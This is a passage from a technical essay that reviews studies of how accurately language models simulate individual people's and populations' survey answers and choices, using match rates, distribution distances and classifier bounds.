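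A predictor could exceed the retest rate of 79.5%. If the two sessions were independent draws from the same distributions, a predictor that knew every person's most likely answer would match at least 79.5% of the time, and possibly up to 89% (the square root of 0.795).

The trained model in the table is Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model that was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. Decision trees trained on those answers, without interviews, reached 72.6%, so a builder with plenty of survey data may not need a frontier model. The interviews could also be shorter, since the match rate fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript.

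None of this information helped the model predict decisions about money. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions of choices in the economic games were off by 0.27 with demographics alone and by 0.29 with the interview and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices differed by 0.21 between the first and second time they played. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that maximise earnings. For a system like Christiano's asset buyer, this result is more relevant than the one on attitudes.

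Park and colleagues note that all their data are in English and that the simulations use a single closed model, which may change between versions. Their original preregistration did not include the combined interview and survey condition. Three of the authors founded a company that develops AI simulations of people, a fourth holds equity in it, and a fifth founded a similar company.

Simulations often get far less information than a two-hour interview provides. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four AI models that were given only a person's demographics, and compared them with statistical baselines built from other respondents' answers. On ten GSS questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched 58.9% of answers, the same as a table that looks up the most common answer among demographically similar people. Logistic regression matched 62.2%. On 16 questions from the World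 Values Survey, with respondents from 63 countries, the lookup table matched 38.8% and the best AI model matched 27.7%.

The models also stated probabilities, and on the GSS questions Sonnet's log loss was 0.84 nats against the baseline's 0.81. This gap doesn't imply a minimum distance from the best prediction, because a model can lose that much by giving a few answers far too little probability. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, where the answer that occurred counts as 1 and every other answer as 0. A predictor's excess Brier score on a question is at most twice the square of its total variation distance from the best prediction, so a gap in this score does imply a minimum distance.

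On the World Values questions, Sonnet scored 0.81 and the baseline 0.74, so Sonnet's average excess is at least 0.07. Leaving sampling error aside, its root-mean-square distance from the best prediction possible from the demographics and the other respondents' answers is at least √(0.07/2), or about 0.19. The distance must be at least that large on some questions, so this set-up cannot achieve an ε of 0.05 on every question.

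Part of the error comes from models overestimating how much group membership determines a person's answers. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Giving the model more information about the person reduces this problem. In a check on 200 people, Park and colleagues found that simulations based on demographics agreed with a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time and with the actual person only 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the simulation of no particular person 64% of the time and with the actual person 73% of the time.

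Correlations need as much care as match rates, because their size depends on whether they are measured across people or across questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tests digital twins, which are simulations of particular people based on detailed data about them. For each question, it measures the correlation across people, which shows how well a predictor identifies who is more likely to agree. Short personas reached 0.145. The twins did better, but their correlation was still only about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. Measuring across questions for each person gives much higher figures, because a predictor can score well by separating statements that almost everyone agrees with from statements that almost nobody agrees with.

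*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 people from a German panel survey and tested 60 set-ups on 183 held-out questions. The best match rate was 78.8%. A match rate depends on how many answers each question offers and how much people agree with one another, so this result is not comparable with the models' match rates in Park's study, which were all lower.

### How well models predict groups

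Someone who simulates a survey usually wants the distribution of answers in a population, so H(x) is the distribution for a randomly chosen member. A survey can measure this distribution on a single question because each respondent gives an independent answer, but the survey has sampling error. If a population splits evenly among four answers, even a perfect prediction will differ from the results of a survey of 100 people by about 0.07 on average, and from those of a survey of 1,000 people by about 0.02.

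Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports a much larger test. Pew used Claude Opus 4.6 to create a digital twin of each respondent in three surveys from early 2026. The three comparisons covered 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 people, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the human results by an average of 12 percentage points, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of questions. Sampling error can't explain such a gap, because each twin stands in for a particular respondent, so chance differences in who was sampled affect both sets of results alike. For a question with four answers, an average error of 12 points per answer gives a total variation distance of 0.24.

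The twins' answers often clustered on a few options. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) gives some of the full distributions. Asked how well "keeps his promises" describes President Trump, 40% of Americans chose "not at all well", compared with 3% of the twins, and the distance between the two distributions is about 0.49. Asked whether the United States or China benefits more from trade between them, 98% of the twins chose China, compared with 42% of Americans.

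This kind of collapse can occur even if every individual guess is sensible. Suppose that, based on the data, each of a thousand people has a 70% chance of saying yes. Guessing yes for everyone gives the best possible match rate, 70%, but predicts that the whole group will say yes. Park and colleagues warn that accuracy for individuals does not guarantee accuracy for a population. Even with interviews and surveys, their simulated answers had only 87% of the real spread.

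Asking the model for probabilities instead of a single answer reduces the problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared group distributions by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average excess log loss from using a half-and-half mixture of two distributions to predict each of them. Measured in bits, it runs from 0 to 1. On the GSS questions, the divergence from the human distribution was 0.056 to 0.090 when the models gave single answers, and 0.011 to 0.023 when they stated probabilities. Applying Pinsker's inequality to both halves gives

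TV ≤ √(2 × ln 2 × divergence)

so with stated probabilities the average distance was at most 0.12 to 0.18, depending on the model. On the World Values questions, for the models that gave mostly valid output, the limit is 0.23 to 0.25. The same models were no better than a lookup table at predicting individuals, so groups are clearly the easier target.

These limits look better than Pew's results partly because the ten GSS questions are well established, and earlier results may have been in the models' training data. Pew also asked about recent events. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), 37% of Americans approved of President Trump's performance in January 2026 and 34% in April, while the twins' estimate was 46% both times. Actual approval had last been about that high in February 2025. The twins' estimates were nearly right for Democrats,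 but in April their estimate for Republicans was 88%, compared with actual approval of 69%.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an unpublished 2010 experiment on instant noodle purchases in Korea, which is unlikely to be in their training data. The models reproduced differences between the experimental conditions reasonably well. But for the number of packets people bought, no model came closer to the human distribution than a baseline that gave the pooled distribution for every condition.

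Narrower groups are harder to predict. Pew's twins had an average error of 12.4 points for all adults, but 15.1 points for Black adults and 16.1 points for Republicans. The twins also tended to exaggerate the differences between groups, as Smith reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026). This can mislead anyone who uses simulated answers to choose a target group. In Chen, Zhu and Zheng's tests, the simulated answers pointed to the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases.

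*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison, combined 20 datasets of opinions, moral choices, economic decisions and other behaviour. It scores models by the total variation distance between their predicted distribution of answers and the human one. A perfect model scores 100, and one that does no better than giving every answer equal probability scores 0. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so its predictions were about 59% as far from the human distribution as equal probabilities would be. On a question where people split 80% to 20%, for example, this would mean a distance of about 0.18 instead of 0.30. Ten models scored below zero. All 45 models date from 2025 or earlier, and all the questions are multiple-choice and in English.

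Another way to express the error is as an equivalent number of real respondents. Simulating a million respondents removes nearly all the sampling error but none of the model's bias, so the usual confidence interval would be far too narrow. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes a method for choosing how many simulated answers to use so that the interval reliably reflects the gap between the model and people. For yes/no questions, this number is also the number of real respondents the model is equivalent to. As a rough illustration, a poll of ten randomly chosen people misses the true share on an evenly split yes/no question by about 12 percentage points on average, which is about the average error of Pew's twins.

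Running the model again does not reduce its bias. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which concerns security surveys, repeated runs with the same model and prompt gave almost identical distributions, but most models were far from the human distribution. The models also tended to give rare answers too much probability, whereas Pew's twins often avoided answers that a fair number of people chose. A builder worried about rare harmful answers therefore cannot assume that a model will overestimate how often people give them.

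### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models predict the whole distribution of answers better, at least before developers train them to be assistants. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 85 models of the same design, trained on the same text with different amounts of computation. As computation increased a hundredfold, log loss fell steadily for predictions of opinions, choices in psychology experiments, and returning survey participants' later answers. Log loss depends on the probabilities a model assigns, so the models improved at more than guessing the most likely answer.

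One exception was human risk aversion, which larger models did not reproduce any better than smaller ones. Even after further training on the task, models with 8 billion parameters did not do noticeably better than models with 0.5 billion. Progress was also slower for populations that appear less often in English web text.

SimBench scores also rose with the logarithm of model size. Hu and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but lowered them on questions where people are most divided. Scores fell on the divided questions because such training rewards a single best response and so concentrates the model's probability on one answer.

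More capable models still had the failures that Chen, Zhu and Zheng found, and the larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest. Newer models can also compress the spread of people's answers more than older ones do. Given only demographics, Claude Opus 5.5 produced answers with only 70% of the real spread, while Park and colleagues found little compression in the older GPT-4o.

Extra reasoning mainly affects which answer a model ranks as most likely. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about the meaning of sentences, each answered by 100 people, and inserted one model's written reasoning into another. On one set of questions, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy. It explained only 9% of the variation in divergence from the human distribution, while the choice of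 model explained 83%. Reasoning brought the distributions slightly closer to the human ones for six of the seven models on this set. For one Qwen model, the divergence fell from 0.093 to 0.080 even though accuracy dropped from 69% to 64%.

More reasoning made little difference to SimBench scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 with a reasoning budget, and o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with higher reasoning effort. Park and colleagues tried several reasoning effort levels on 64 participants and saw no difference in accuracy.

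Combining models may help more than longer reasoning. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), pooling all the models' outputs gave a distribution closer to human judgements, though people's judgements were still closer to one another. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) shows that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 were accurate on partly different questions. When models differ in this way, a sleeping-experts method can do better than using one model for every question.

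### Predicting whole runs of behaviour

A model can predict each next choice well and still behave unrealistically when it generates a series of choices from its own earlier answers. Suppose a gambler stays at the same slot machine nine times out of ten. A model that always predicts the gambler's last machine is right 90% of the time, but if it generates a series this way, it never changes machines.

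This difference is at the centre of a dispute over Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that its developers trained further on human choices from 160 psychology experiments. *Centaur* (2024), the preprint of a 2025 *Nature* article, reported that the model predicted held-out behaviour better than cognitive models built for particular tasks. It also reported that whole runs generated by the model resembled the range of human runs, not just the average participant.

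*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) accepts that Centaur predicts well, but reports that the model's generated behaviour systematically diverges from human data. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) says that data from Centaur and similar models is often hard to distinguish from human behaviour. Centaur scored 8.5 on SimBench, whose questions are mostly unlike Centaur's training data, while an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model it is built on scored 16.6.

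In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), Centaur simulated 25 participants for each of fifty experiments. AI agents developed theories from the results, and the researchers tested these theories on ten human experiments. They concluded that theories from simulated data can generalise to people. This requires the simulated runs to preserve the patterns that the theories describe, but the runs could still differ greatly from human ones in other ways. A computation that calls a predictor many times needs a closer match to people, because its result can also depend on how answers correlate in ways that no theory mentions.

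### Telling real answers from simulated ones

For free text, researchers can train a classifier to separate real answers from simulated ones. Its balanced accuracy a is the average of its success rates on the two kinds. A judge who sees one answer is right at most (1 + TV)/2 of the time, so

TV ≥ 2a − 1

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) is an older example, in which a simple classifier recognised 72% of human image captions and 83% of machine captions. Its balanced accuracy of 0.775 implies a distance of at least 0.55. The classifier never saw the images, which only made its task harder, so if people and machines captioned the same images, the average distance per image is also at least 0.55. Human judges did much worse on the same task, so their difficulty in telling the captions apart was not evidence of a small distance.

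A builder who wants to limit the average distance between a person's answer and the prediction for the same question has to use real and predicted answers to the same questions. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) instead trained a classifier to separate AI-written social media replies from an equal number of randomly chosen human messages. If the two sets differ in topic, the classifier can use that difference, and the formula then limits only the distance between the two collections.

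Even then, the classifier may succeed on punctuation or sentence length alone. If only the decision matters, the builder can first sort the texts by decision, and the bound then applies to the decisions.
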